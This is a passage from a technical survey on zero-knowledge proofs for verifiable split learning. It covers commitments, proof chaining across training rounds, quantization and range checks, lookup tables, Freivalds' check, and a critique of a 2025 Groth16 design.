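The backward pass uses the number $-1$ from the forward pass. If the server could prove the two relations with different intermediate values, it could treat the first ReLU input as positive in the backward pass. The whole of $(1, 2)$ would then pass through, and the server could prove the wrong gradient, $W^{\top}(1, 2) = (4, 7)$. So the relations have to share one set of intermediate values. In the U-shaped variant, the server must return $u$ before it receives $g_u$, so it can either make one proof at the end of the round or make two proofs joined by a commitment to the intermediate values. The parties also have to agree on details that a programmer normally leaves to the software,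 such as the derivative of ReLU at exactly zero.

Leaving out a relation allows a familiar kind of cheating. The server can skip its training step if the update relation is missing, or hijack the client's layers if the backward relation is missing. If $g_z$ were not a public input, the server could also prove that it updated its own weights correctly and still send the client a made-up $g_z$. Zheng and colleagues require that the new weights of the party holding the upper layers equal the old ones minus the learning rate times a gradient, and that this gradient be the true derivative of the loss. Both formulas concern that party's own weights. The gradient it returns to the others falls under the paper's broader goal that all exchanged gradients come from correct execution. The circuit of Alaa and colleagues contains only an update equation, with the old and new values public.

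### Why the weights need a commitment

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the plain form of a proof about a hidden model, which shows that the prover knows some weights $w$ such that $y = f(x; w)$. As in the one-weight network, the server can still choose weights to fit a wrong answer. To return $(0, 8)$ instead of $(0, 7)$, it only has to set $b = (-6, 1)$.

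The server can forge a gradient just as easily. To send the client $(-6, 2)$, it changes the second row of $W$ to $(-3, 1)$ and the second entry of $b$ to 15. The output is still $(0, 7)$, because $-9 + 1 + 15 = 7$, but the gradient is now $W^{\top}(0, 2) = (-6, 2)$. The same method works for any gradient, including one from a hijacker's discriminator. A batch leaves less room for forgery, since one set of weights must fit all the examples. But a large server partition can have many times more weights than a batch has numbers, so the client cannot rely on the batch to expose a forgery.

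A company that sells a model's answers could use the same freedom to swap in a cheaper model, which is the example in *zkComposer* (2026). Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Artemis*, describe the usual way to tie a proof to a commitment, a commit-and-prove SNARK. It replaces the original relation $\mathcal{R}$ by

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathsf{Com}} = \{(x, c;\; w, \rho) : (x, w) \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and } c = \mathsf{Com}(w; \rho)\},$$

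so that the commitment $c$ becomes a public input and the prover must use the weights inside it.

The server has to send $C_t$ before it sees the cut activations. Otherwise it could choose $b = (-6, 1)$ after seeing $z$ and commit to that.

Linking the commitment to the proof can take a lot of computation. Many systems recompute the commitment inside the circuit, usually as a hash. Lycklama and colleagues found that with existing methods, these checks took more than 90% of the prover's time for some large models. For the image network VGG, their method reduced the overhead from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. They measured inference, where one commitment can be reused for any number of proofs. In training, the weights change, so every round needs a new commitment.

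### Linking the rounds

Call the round above round 1. The client has since updated its layers, and in round 2 it sends $z = (1, 3)$. With the new weights, the honest output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 3 - 6,\; -2 + 9 - 1) = (0, 6).$$

The old weights would give $(0, 13)$. A server that skipped its update could present the old commitment $C_1$ again and correctly prove that the committed weights give $(0, 13)$. It could also commit to a different model. The client therefore has to keep $C_2$, the commitment from the round 1 proof, and accept only that as the starting point of round 2. If the client does this in every round, the server's weights at any time follow from $C_1$ and the batches. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues have each party commit to its weights again after every update.

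The commitment must cover everything the server carries over from round to round. Many training methods use momentum, a running average of past gradients, and take each step along that average. If the commitment left the average out, the server could invent a value for it in each round to justify any new weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) accordingly includes the optimiser's state in the witness, along with the batches and the activations.

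The chain is harder to check when there are several clients. Suppose one hospital takes part in round 1 and comes back in round 5, while a second hospital supplies the batches in between. The first hospital holds $C_2$, and the server presents $C_5$. To check the missing rounds directly, the first hospital would need the second one's cut activations, which are private. A commitment to those activations can replace them, but then the server could invent a batch and attribute it to a hospital that never sent one. To prevent this, the second hospital would have to sign its commitments. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues suggest signatures for a similar problem, where a trainer must show that its inputs came from a certain foundation model.

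The returning client would also rather not check every missed round separately. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which, after each training step, the prover publishes a new commitment and one short proof covering all steps so far. The proof's size and checking time do not grow with the number of steps, which does not have to be fixed in advance.

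A long chain weakens the guarantee slightly, because a cheating server needs to break only one link. Breaking a scheme with $n$ bits of security takes roughly $2^n$ operations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a training run of millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security, so the proofs and hashes must each have more than 125 bits for the whole run to keep 100.

### Replaying an old proof

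If the client's batch were part of the witness, the server would have to prove only that some batch, together with the committed weights, gives the returned values. The server could then ignore the client's batch and run its layers on old or invented activations. If the statement also left out the current commitment, the server could reuse an old proof. In round 2 it could resend $(0, 7)$ and $(2, 8)$ with the proof from round 1.

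The client prevents this by verifying the proof against the $z$ and $g_u$ that it sent in this round. For example, a proof made for $z = (3, 1)$ fails when checked against $z = (1, 3)$. If the client sends the same activations twice, the chain of commitments usually exposes a replayed proof, because the weights have changed in the meantime.

The round number deals with two remaining cases: clients that miss rounds, and rounds that use random numbers. If a hospital misses some rounds and returns in round 5, the server could present $C_2$ as current without the hospital noticing. In a round that uses random numbers, a repeated proof would mean repeated randomness. The round number has to enter an equation, for instance as a number that the server commits to along with the weights, because a public input that no equation uses restricts nothing. The clients also need a shared record of which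 round it is. In Zheng and colleagues' design, all commitments go into a public log.

### Choices the server should not have

In the small example, once the parties have fixed $C_1$, the batch, the gradient $g_u$ and the learning rate, only one output, one cut gradient and one pair of new weights satisfy the three relations. If the statement leaves any value open, the server can choose among several answers that satisfy them.

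In the simplest case, a server that is allowed to choose the learning rate $\eta$ can set it to zero and prove an update that changes nothing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* treats the hyperparameters as fixed, so a proof fails if the trainer alters them. A proof also fails if the trainer skips or reorders updates.

The starting weights are harder to deal with, because the chain is valid for whatever model the server starts with. With $b = (-1000, -1000)$, the layer returns $(0, 0)$ for all ordinary activations, the gradient at the cut is $(0, 0)$, and the update doesn't change the weights. All three relations hold in every round, but no learning takes place. A client would notice this because its loss would not fall, but it would probably miss a backdoor in the starting model.

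In *zkDL* (2023), the trainer commits to the training data, the labels and the initial weights. This stops it from changing them later but doesn't restrict how it chooses them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require training to start from a public pre-trained model or from random weights. Anyone can compute the commitment to a public model, so the client can check the server's commitment against it. For random weights, someone must supply the randomness, which raises a problem specific to split learning.

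Garg and colleagues assume that everyone knows the initial weights. The final model still stays secret in their setting because the verifier never sees the training data. A sole client in split learning knows every $z$ and every $g_u$, so if it also knew the initial weights, it could repeat the server's arithmetic and compute the current weights. To prevent this, the two sides can generate the seed together. The server commits to a secret random number, the client replies with its own random number, and the server derives the initial weights from the sum and proves that it did so. Neither side controls the sum, and only the server knows it.

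The order of the training data raises the same concern in general proofs of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite undetectable attacks in which the trainer orders the data so that the model behaves differently on certain inputs. In their protocol, the trainer first commits to the data and then takes the order from a public source of random bits. If no such source exists, the trainer derives the order from the root of a hash tree over the data. This is somewhat weaker, since a trainer could keep altering a record and rehashing until it got an order it wanted. In split learning, the client sets the order of its own examples when it sends them, but with several clients the server may still decide whose batch comes next.

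Some training methods also use random numbers within a round, such as dropout, which switches off a random selection of units in each step. A server that picks the selection itself could switch off the second unit in the small layer and truthfully return $(0, 0)$ as both output and gradient. Garg and colleagues note that the verifier can generate the randomness to prevent this. In split learning, the client can send a fresh seed with each batch.

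### When the proof has to hide something

The client always needs soundness and succinctness. Zero knowledge protects the server, and it matters only if the server keeps its weights or any labels it holds secret from the client. Kang and colleagues treat the combinations of public and hidden data separately. Either the input or the weights may be public, and the prover publishes a hash of whatever stays hidden.

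When a client such as a hospital fine-tunes an openly published model on a rented server, the starting weights are public. If it is the only client, it could in principle work out all the later weights too. A succinct proof without zero knowledge is then enough, and the commitment need not hide anything. Lycklama and colleagues note that this can greatly reduce the overhead. EZKL, a tool for proving machine-learning computations, omits the random values that would hide the committed data and links the proof to the commitment with almost no extra work.

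When several clients take part, hiding the server's weights also protects them from one another, even if the model is open. In the small example, the second row of $W$ changed by $(-3, -1)$ and the second entry of $b$ by $-1$. Dividing the first change by the second gives $(3, 1)$, which is exactly the client's $z$. If the server published its weights after each round, other clients could compute these activations and perhaps reconstruct the data behind them. Averaging over a batch blurs the values but does not reliably protect them.

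The labels can also be secret. In Zheng and colleagues' setting, the party with the upper layers owns the labels, and the banks or insurers that send it activations do not know them. The labels must then be part of the witness instead of the public inputs, and the party must commit to them separately so that it cannot change them between rounds.

Where weights do need to stay secret, zero knowledge protects only the proof. The protocol's messages are public inputs and can reveal a lot. The client in the example sees that the first output is 0, so it concludes that the first unit is off and that the second unit received the gradient 2. Halving $(2, 8)$ gives $(1, 4)$, the second row of $W$. From the output 7, the client can then work out that the second entry of $b$ is 0. Weights are harder to recover from deeper partitions, but no proof system can hide what can be inferred from the server's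 answers.

The commitment can also leak information about the weights. An ordinary hash of the weights lets the client test guesses. If the client knew that the six numbers in $W$ and $b$ were whole numbers between $-10$ and $10$, it could find them by hashing all 86 million or so combinations. It could also test whether the server is running a particular public model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prevent this by adding a random salt to the weights before hashing, and $\rho_t$ above serves the same purpose. Lycklama and colleagues describe a subtler leak in one recent construction, which arises when a prover makes many proofs against the same commitment, as a server with frozen layers would.

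### Proofs of training in general

The three relations are a special case of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Garg and colleagues define one for a public learning algorithm that takes data and randomness and returns a model. The prover shows that it has a dataset and a model that match separate commitments, and that the algorithm turns the dataset into the model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) writes this as $M \leftarrow \mathcal{T}(D, J)$, with data $D$ and randomness $J$, and uses a single commitment for $M$, $D$ and $J$. *ZKBoost* (2026), for models made of decision trees, requires that a prover with an accepted proof "knows" such a dataset and model.

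In these definitions the prover holds both the data and the model, and the verifier holds neither, so much of the guarantee depends on the commitment to the data. Garg and colleagues assume that the trainer commits honestly to its data. A split-learning client doesn't need this assumption for its own batches, because it supplied them. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes an arrangement closer to split learning, in which the verifier itself commits to the data or the model before delegating the task, and the training circuit outputs a commitment to the updated parameters.

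The more important difference is that in most of these systems, the verifier wants assurance about the finished model, and some recent work drops the training steps from the statement. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the public inputs are the architecture, the training objective, a set of evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value. The proof shows that the committed model reaches this value on those texts. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) lets a model provider certify a property of a model relative to a committed dataset without showing that it followed any prescribed training steps. Its threat model excludes forged datasets.

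Each gradient the server sends needs a proof, because the client acts on every one it receives. Proving only the outcome of training could avoid much of the computation needed to prove every step, but it would not protect a split-learning client. A hijacking server could keep an honest copy of its layers, commit to that copy and truthfully prove that it performs well, after already using false gradients to reconstruct the client's data.

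## Turning network layers into constraints

The server's three relations contain real numbers, which a GPU approximates in floating point. Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, so the server must restate every layer in whole numbers before proving anything about it.

A circuit can imitate floating-point arithmetic, but it needs extra equations for the exponent, normalisation and rounding in every operation. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, compared floating-point and integer proofs of the matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model. Extrapolating from eight columns of each product, they estimated that the floating-point proof would take more than 1,200 times as long. Most systems for proving machine learning therefore keep floating point out of the circuit, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

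### From real numbers to field elements

Quantization replaces real numbers with whole ones. Alaa and colleagues use the formula

$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{s} \right\rfloor + z_0,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor and $z_0$, the zero point, is the whole number that stands for 0. To fit values between $-1$ and $1.55$ into the range from 0 to 255, take $s = 0.01$ and $z_0 = 100$. The value 0.237 becomes $23 + 100 = 123$. The reverse formula $s(q - z_0)$ gives 0.23, an error of 0.007, and the error always stays below $s$.

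A zero point complicates multiplication, since $(q_1 - z_1)(q_2 - z_2)$ expands into four terms. Many systems set it to zero and choose a power of two as the scale. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for example, rounds $2^b x$ to the nearest whole number, which is fixed-point arithmetic with $b$ binary digits after the point. The scale can vary within a network. The networks in *Certified but Private* (2026) typically use one scale per layer. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving language-model outputs, uses 15 fractional digits for normalised values between $-1$ and 1 but only 9 for sums of squares, which can reach 64.

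The whole numbers then become elements of the finite field, where arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$. With $p = 101$, the element 100 stands for $-1$, because $100 + 1$ wraps around to 0. Sums and products are correct as long as the true result lies between $-50$ and 50. Outside that range, they wrap around. For example, $7 \times 16 = 112$ becomes 11, which satisfies the same equations in the circuit as a true result of 11.

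### Rescaling and overflow

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional digits. With $b = 12$, the scale is 4,096, so 0.3 becomes 1,229 and 0.7 becomes 2,867. Their product is 3,523,543, at a scale of $4{,}096^2$. To return to the original scale, the server divides by 4,096 and rounds, which gives 860, or about 0.21.

A circuit has no rounding operation, so the server supplies the rounded result $c$ and a remainder $r$ as part of the witness, and the circuit checks that

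$$3{,}523{,}543 + 2{,}048 = 4{,}096\,c + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 4{,}096.$$

Adding half of 4,096 turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest integer. An honest server gets $c = 860$ and $r = 3{,}031$. Without the condition on $r$, the server could choose $c = 0$ and put everything into the remainder, turning 0.21 into 0.

The condition on $r$ is a range check, and the simplest way to enforce one is bit decomposition. The server supplies twelve values $\beta_0, \dots, \beta_{11}$. The circuit checks that $\beta_k(1 - \beta_k) = 0$ for each, so every value must be 0 or 1, and that $\sum_k 2^k \beta_k = r$. Together these checks ensure that $r$ is between 0 and 4,095.

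The result $c$ also needs a range check, because the equation holds only modulo $p$. In the field with 101 elements, dividing 10 by 4 and rounding down should give $c = 2$, since $10 = 4 \times 2 + 2$. But $4 \times 27 + 3 = 111$ also equals 10 in this field, so $c = 27$ with an allowed remainder of 3 passes too. If the circuit also requires $c \le 24$, the right-hand side is at most 99, so it cannot wrap around and only $c = 2$ passes.

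The room for intermediate values depends on the field. Groth16 and the usual form of PLONK use primes of around 254 bits, so any single intermediate value fits easily. The server must still rescale at some point, because at 12 fractional bits per multiplication, about twenty layers would fill the field. Faster provers use primes of about 31 bits, which leave far less room. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system of this kind for language models, notes that a sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers reaches $2^{29}$, within a factor of four of the prime. If a value doesn't fit, the circuit must split it across several field elements, which sharply increases the number of constraints.

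### Counting the constraints in a small layer

The two-unit layer from the previous section had $W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$, $b = (-6, 0)$, input $z = (3, 1)$ and gradient $g_u = (1, 2)$. These are all whole numbers, so its forward and backward passes need no rescaling. Each constraint in a Groth16 circuit sets the product of two sums equal to a third sum. Additions fit inside these sums, so the number of constraints depends mainly on the number of multiplications.

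In the forward pass, four constraints compute the products $m_{jk} = W_{jk} z_k$. The inputs to ReLU are the sums $a_1 = m_{11} + m_{12} + b_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = m_{21} + m_{22} + b_2 = 7$, which need no extra constraints.

**ReLU.** A constraint can multiply and add, but it cannot directly test whether a number is positive. The server therefore supplies the eight bits of $a_j + 127$. The top bit, $\sigma_j$, is 1 exactly when $a_j \ge 1$. Here $a_1 + 127 = 126$, or 01111110 in binary, so $\sigma_1 = 0$, and $a_2 + 127 = 134$, or 10000110, so $\sigma_2 = 1$. Each unit takes eight constraints to check the bits, one to check their sum and one for the output $u_j = \sigma_j a_j$. This encoding works for inputs from $-127$ to 128.

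**Backward pass.** The same bits switch the gradient on or off through $\delta_j = \sigma_j g_{u,j}$, so both passes must treat the same units as active. Because $\sigma_j = 0$ when $a_j = 0$, the circuit sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Computing $g_z = W^{\top}\delta = (2, 8)$ takes four more multiplications.

With a learning rate of one half, the update step uses four constraints of the form $\delta_j z_k = 2(W_{jk} - W'_{jk})$ to determine the new weights and two more to determine the new biases.

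| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Products in the forward pass | 4 |
| ReLU, two units at 10 each | 20 |
| Gradient through ReLU | 2 |
| Products in the backward pass | 4 |
| Update of weights and biases | 6 |
| Total, without the commitments | 36 |

The two ReLUs account for more than half of the constraints, although a processor would compute each in a single step. The updated weights are whole numbers only because the products $\delta_j z_k$ happen to be even. If one were odd, the circuit would need a remainder and a range check for the update as well.

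PLONK-style systems arrange the same work in rows of a table. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) uses one row per weight, which multiplies the weight by its input and adds the result to a running total. It leaves out rows whose weight is zero, since they don't change the total. Setting half the weights of the image network ResNet-20 to zero roughly halved the memory the prover needed. The circuit places the weights in columns that the verification key fixes in advance, which is fine for a finished model. In training, the weights change after every round, so they have to be in the witness, and a weight that is zero in one round may not be zero in the next.

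### Division, softmax and lookup tables

Division causes a similar problem because field division can give a different result from ordinary division. In the field with 101 elements, 7 divided by 2 is 54, because $2 \times 54 = 108$ wraps to 7. To prove an ordinary quotient, the server again supplies a result and a remainder. When the divisor is hidden, the bound on the remainder is hidden too, so checking the remainder takes two range checks.

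The softmax function combines division with an exponential. It turns a list of scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(v)_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}.$$

A server must compute softmax if its partition contains the attention layers of a language model. In the basic variant of split learning, it usually computes softmax for the loss too. A polynomial can approximate the exponential in softmax, but an accurate one has a high degree and needs many multiplications.

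Lookup tables avoid most of the constraints that rounding and non-linear functions would otherwise need. The parties fix a table of pairs $(x, f(x))$ in advance, and the server proves that each input-output pair in the circuit appears in the table. A lookup takes the same work whether $f$ is ReLU or an exponential. A table that lists the numbers from 0 to 4,095 also serves as a range check, so lookups can handle both rounding and non-linear functions, as they do in *Certified but Private*.

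One widely used method, LogUp, turns membership in a table into an equation between fractions. Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the circuit uses the values 1, 3 and 3. The server commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, here 0, 1, 0 and 2 times. It then proves that

$$\frac{1}{Z-1} + \frac{1}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-3} = \frac{0}{Z} + \frac{1}{Z-1} + \frac{0}{Z-2} + \frac{2}{Z-3}$$

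at a random point $Z$. If the circuit used a 5, the left side would contain $1/(Z-5)$, which no choice of counts on the right could match. The exception is a value that occurs exactly $p$ times, since $p$ equals 0 in the field. Solberg's largest proof makes about $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups in a field of about $2 \times 10^9$ elements, so the system splits them into smaller groups.

For the two-unit layer, a 256-row table of triples $(a, \sigma, u)$ replaces the 20 ReLU constraints with two lookups. This is inefficient for two units because the server also has to process the table, but thousands of units could share the same table.

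Solberg handles softmax with two tables:

1. The server names the largest score in a row, $M$, and the circuit computes each difference $M - v_j$.
2. It looks up $e^{-(M - v_j)}$, suitably scaled, for each difference. The table has no entries for negative inputs, so the lookup fails if $M$ is smaller than any score. A separate check shows that $M$ is one of the scores.
3. The circuit adds up the results to get the denominator, shifts it into a 16-bit range and looks up its reciprocal.
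4. It multiplies by the reciprocal and rescales.

Large tables slow down proving. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two tables for the language model GPT-2 Small from $2^{16}$ to $2^{24}$ entries, the whole proof took 2.6 times as long. Shrinking them from $2^{16}$ to $2^8$ entries saved almost no time, because the tables were already a small part of the work.

The range of a function's inputs determines how large its table must be, and a few outliers can widen that range. Maheri and colleagues shrink it using the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $c$, which lets them scale down the weights entering a unit and scale up those leaving it without changing the network's output. This cut the prover's memory by 39% for ResNet-20 but by under 1% for another image network, MobileNet. The method suits finished models better than training, because the rescaled network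 takes different gradient steps.

Groth16 does not natively support lookups, so a system that uses plain Groth16 has to decompose every ReLU input and every remainder into bits. *Bionetta* (2025) adds lookups through a variant called UltraGroth.

### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication. For a layer with a 512 by 512 weight matrix $W$ and a batch of 32 inputs as the columns of a matrix $Z$, computing $A = WZ$ takes $512 \times 512 \times 32$, or about 8.4 million, multiplications. A circuit that repeated these multiplications would need one constraint for each.

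The server has already computed $A$ on its GPU, however, and the circuit only has to check it. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, draws a random vector $r$ of 32 field elements and tests whether

$$Ar = W(Zr).$$

The circuit computes $Zr$ first, so it never multiplies two matrices. This step takes $512 \times 32 = 16{,}384$ multiplications, multiplying the result by $W$ takes 262,144, and computing $Ar$ takes another 16,384. The total is 294,912, about 28 times fewer than computing $WZ$ directly. The saving comes from the batch, but for a single input the check takes no fewer multiplications than the product.

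If $A$ is wrong, some row of $A - WZ$ has a nonzero entry. If we fix every entry of $r$ except the one that multiplies this entry, exactly one value of the remaining entry makes the row's product with $r$ zero. A wrong $A$ therefore passes with probability at most $1/p$. Zheng and colleagues prove the same bound for a related check on embedding tables.

This probability is negligible with a 254-bit prime but about one in two billion with a 31-bit prime. That is too high for a non-interactive proof, where the server derives $r$ from a hash and can keep altering $A$ until it gets a favorable $r$. Solberg's system therefore draws its random values from a larger field with about $2^{124}$ elements.

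The server must also commit to $A$ before it learns $r$. Suppose the small layer processes a batch of two inputs, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Without the bias,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ 7 & 13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the server knows that $r = (2, 1)$, it can replace the second row with $(8, 11)$. Both rows give 27 when multiplied by $r$, so the check passes. If the server had committed to the false row first, a fresh vector such as $(1, 1)$ would have given 19 instead of 20. The server must also fix $W$ and $Z$ before it learns $r$, for the same reason.

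Sum-check systems combine the rows of $A$ at random as well as its columns, leaving a single sum of 512 products that the sum-check protocol can verify.

Once the matrix product can be checked with few constraints, the other operations account for most of the proving work. The 512-unit layer has 16,384 outputs per batch. A bitwise ReLU on 16-bit numbers takes 18 constraints, so the activations need 294,912 constraints, as many as the multiplications in the matrix check. Each output also needs rescaling before the ReLU, which in Solberg's system requires one committed value and two lookups, or three in some cases.

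### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the image values beneath them and adds the products to get one output. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels needs $9 \times 64 \times 64 \times 256$, or about 9.4 million, multiplications for a 16 by 16 image.

This convolution can be written as a matrix product. Each patch becomes a column of $9 \times 64 = 576$ numbers, so the 256 patches form a matrix $Z$ of size 576 by 256. The kernels form a matrix $W$ of size 64 by 576, and the layer computes $A = WZ$. Freivalds' check then takes 147,456 multiplications for $Zr$, 36,864 for the product with $W$ and 16,384 for $Ar$, about 47 times fewer than the convolution. A single image is enough to make the check worthwhile because it supplies 256 columns. The circuit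 must also ensure that overlapping patches contain the same pixel values, which PLONK does with copy constraints between rows. Specialised protocols also exist, starting with zkCNN, which Solberg credits with introducing a sum-check argument for convolutions.

### What training adds

Inference, the use of a finished network, consists of the forward pass alone. Training adds two more matrix products for each layer. With $\Delta$ for the gradients that arrive at the layer's outputs, one column per example, the backward pass computes $W^{\top}\Delta$, and the weight update needs $\Delta Z^{\top}$. Freivalds' check works for all three:

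| Product in the 512-unit layer | Multiplications in full | With Freivalds' check | Results to rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $WZ$ (forward) | 8,388,608 | 294,912 | 16,384 |
| $W^{\top}\Delta$ (backward) | 8,388,608 | 294,912 | 16,384 |
| $\Delta Z^{\top}$ (weight gradient) | 8,388,608 | 294,912 | 262,144 |

The last column shows why training takes more than three times the work of inference. The update changes every weight, so the server has to round each new weight and prove a range check for it, which takes 16 times as many roundings as the forward pass. The server must then commit to all the new weights. In Zheng and colleagues' test on the small image network LeNet, proving the backward stage took about 1.7 times as long as proving the forward stage.

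Activation functions other than ReLU need additional tables for their derivatives. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, also divide by a square root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a table of reciprocal square roots and interpolates between its entries.

Training also requires more precision. With 12 fractional bits, the smallest change to a weight is $1/4{,}096$, or about 0.00024. If the learning rate and the gradient are both 0.01, the step is 0.0001, which rounds to zero. The server can then prove that it computed every update correctly even though the weight never changes. The usual remedy is to store the weights with more fractional bits than the matrix products use, so that small steps can accumulate.

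### What quantization does to accuracy

Image networks lose little accuracy in fixed point. With 12 fractional digits, Maheri and colleagues found that ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.7% in floating point to 67.9%, and a small vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 71.4%.

Language models are more sensitive to reduced precision. Yoon and colleagues tested nine of them using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Cutting the weights to 8 bits raised perplexity by at most about 20%. Cutting the activations to 8 bits raised it more than tenfold in most of the models, which needed at least 12 or 14 bits to come close to their original quality. Extra bits added almost nothing to proving time as long as the products still fitted in the field.

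Lookup tables degraded some models even more. One normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B had inputs ranging from 0 to about 65,461. With $2^{16}$ table entries, the grid points were almost exactly 1 apart, so 66% of the inputs were rounded to zero and the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Using $2^{24}$ entries for this one function and $2^{16}$ for the others restored the original perplexity.

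Yoon and colleagues mostly fix the scales in advance, because proofs require more computation when scales depend on the input. Solberg instead gives each row of activations its own power-of-two scale and proves that it is the smallest that fits. With this scheme, 8-bit inputs to the matrix products were workable. On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's perplexity was 8.3% higher than that of the 16-bit floating-point original, and the two models had the same most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

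All of these results are for inference, and there is much less evidence for training. Zheng and colleagues trained a loan-default model to 99.39% accuracy, compared with 98.89% for the same model in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. This is reassuring, but the label-holding party trained only around 100 weights. Rounding errors could build up over thousands of rounds in a large model, and a model this small would not show that.

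### Agreeing on the exact computation

The proof covers only the quantized layer, not the floating-point layer it was derived from. If the server runs its usual GPU code and sends the client those results, an honest server's proof will fail, because the floating-point results differ from the quantized ones in their last digits. The server therefore has to return the integer results.

The parties also could not just agree to treat the GPU's output as correct, because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of terms in an order that can change with the software and the batch size, so ordinary floating-point inference is, as Solberg puts it, not a fixed function of its inputs.

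Integer arithmetic solves this only if the specification is complete. Alaa and colleagues' formula rounds down, so with $s = 0.01$ it turns 0.237 into 23 before adding the zero point, whereas rounding to the nearest integer gives 24. The specification must also cover negative numbers, since rounding $-7/4$ down gives $-2$, but integer division in many programming languages gives $-1$. Every entry in the lookup tables must match too. Solberg recomputes doubtful entries with 60-digit arithmetic and publishes a hash of all the constants. The verifier must get this hash from somewhere other than the server, because a server that supplied its own tables could choose the functions it proves.

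In split learning, the client should round its cut-layer activations to the agreed format before sending them, so that both sides use the same public inputs. The client's own layers can stay in floating point unless the server wants proofs of them. The parties must specify the backward pass separately, because a rounded function is flat between its jumps and its true derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. The server instead proves that it evaluated the usual gradient formula in fixed-point arithmetic.

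*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is looser and accepts any value within a set tolerance of the expected one. This absorbs rounding differences, but it also lets a server choose any value in that interval.

Finally, the specification must define what happens when a number leaves its range. Solberg's integer function is undefined on some inputs, and an honest prover has to abort on them. For a finished model, the parties can measure the ranges beforehand on sample data. During training, the weights and activations drift, so a scale that fitted in round 1 may be too small by round 10,000. The parties can agree to clip values at the limit or to change the scale at set rounds, but they must write the chosen rule into the circuit. Otherwise, an honest server will eventually be unable to prove its work.

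## The 2025 design with Groth16 proofs

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, which Alaa and colleagues published in November 2025, applies Groth16 to an image network that many clients train with one server. Clients and the server must both supply proofs, which aims to stop clients from sending made-up activations and the server from sending back made-up gradients.

It uses the basic variant of split learning, in which the server computes the loss. In outline, a round proceeds as follows:

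1. The client runs its layers on a batch and obtains the cut activations.
2. A proving entity, separate from the client and the server, generates a Groth16 proof for the client's forward pass.
3. A verifying entity, also separate, checks that proof.
4. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss and runs the backward pass.
5. The proving entity generates a proof for the server's work.
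6. The verifying entity checks it.
7. The client takes the gradient through its own layers and updates them.

The last step has no proof, so the server has to trust the client's update.

### Trusting the prover

Alaa and colleagues assume that both entities are trustworthy. This is an odd assumption for the proving entity, because soundness exists to protect a verifier from a dishonest prover. If everyone already trusts the prover, its signed statement that the round was correct gives as much assurance as a proof and takes far less work. The proving entity could even rerun the server's layers and compare the results, which would take much less work than proving the computation.

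A separate prover also weakens privacy. It needs the witness, so it sees whatever the server wants to hide from the client. The problem is worse on the client's side, because the witness for a full proof of the client's forward pass includes the client's images. A hospital that adopted split learning to keep its scans on its own machines would have to send them to the prover.

The proving entity runs Groth16's setup too, so everyone also has to trust it to destroy the trapdoor.

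The verifying entity is easier to remove, because a client that has the verification key can check a Groth16 proof itself. The check is fast if there are few public inputs. A client that relies on another party's verdict is exposed if that party colludes with the server.

Alaa and colleagues remark that the client and the server could do the proving themselves. This would be better because the server would prove its work directly to the client, and the client would keep its data. Someone other than the server would still have to run the setup or take part in it. The drawback is that the client would have to prove its own forward pass. A client that chose split learning because it lacked computing power may find this harder than the training it handed over.

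### The printed circuit

Who runs the prover matters less if the circuit itself leaves room for cheating. The circuit in the paper has two parts. One computes a weighted sum $U' = KU$, and the other adds the result to the old weights. Together they give

$$W' = W + KU.$$

The new weights $W'$, the old weights $W$ and the coefficients $K$ are public inputs, and $U$ is the witness.

In whole numbers, with scales $s$ and zero points $z$ for each matrix, the second part becomes

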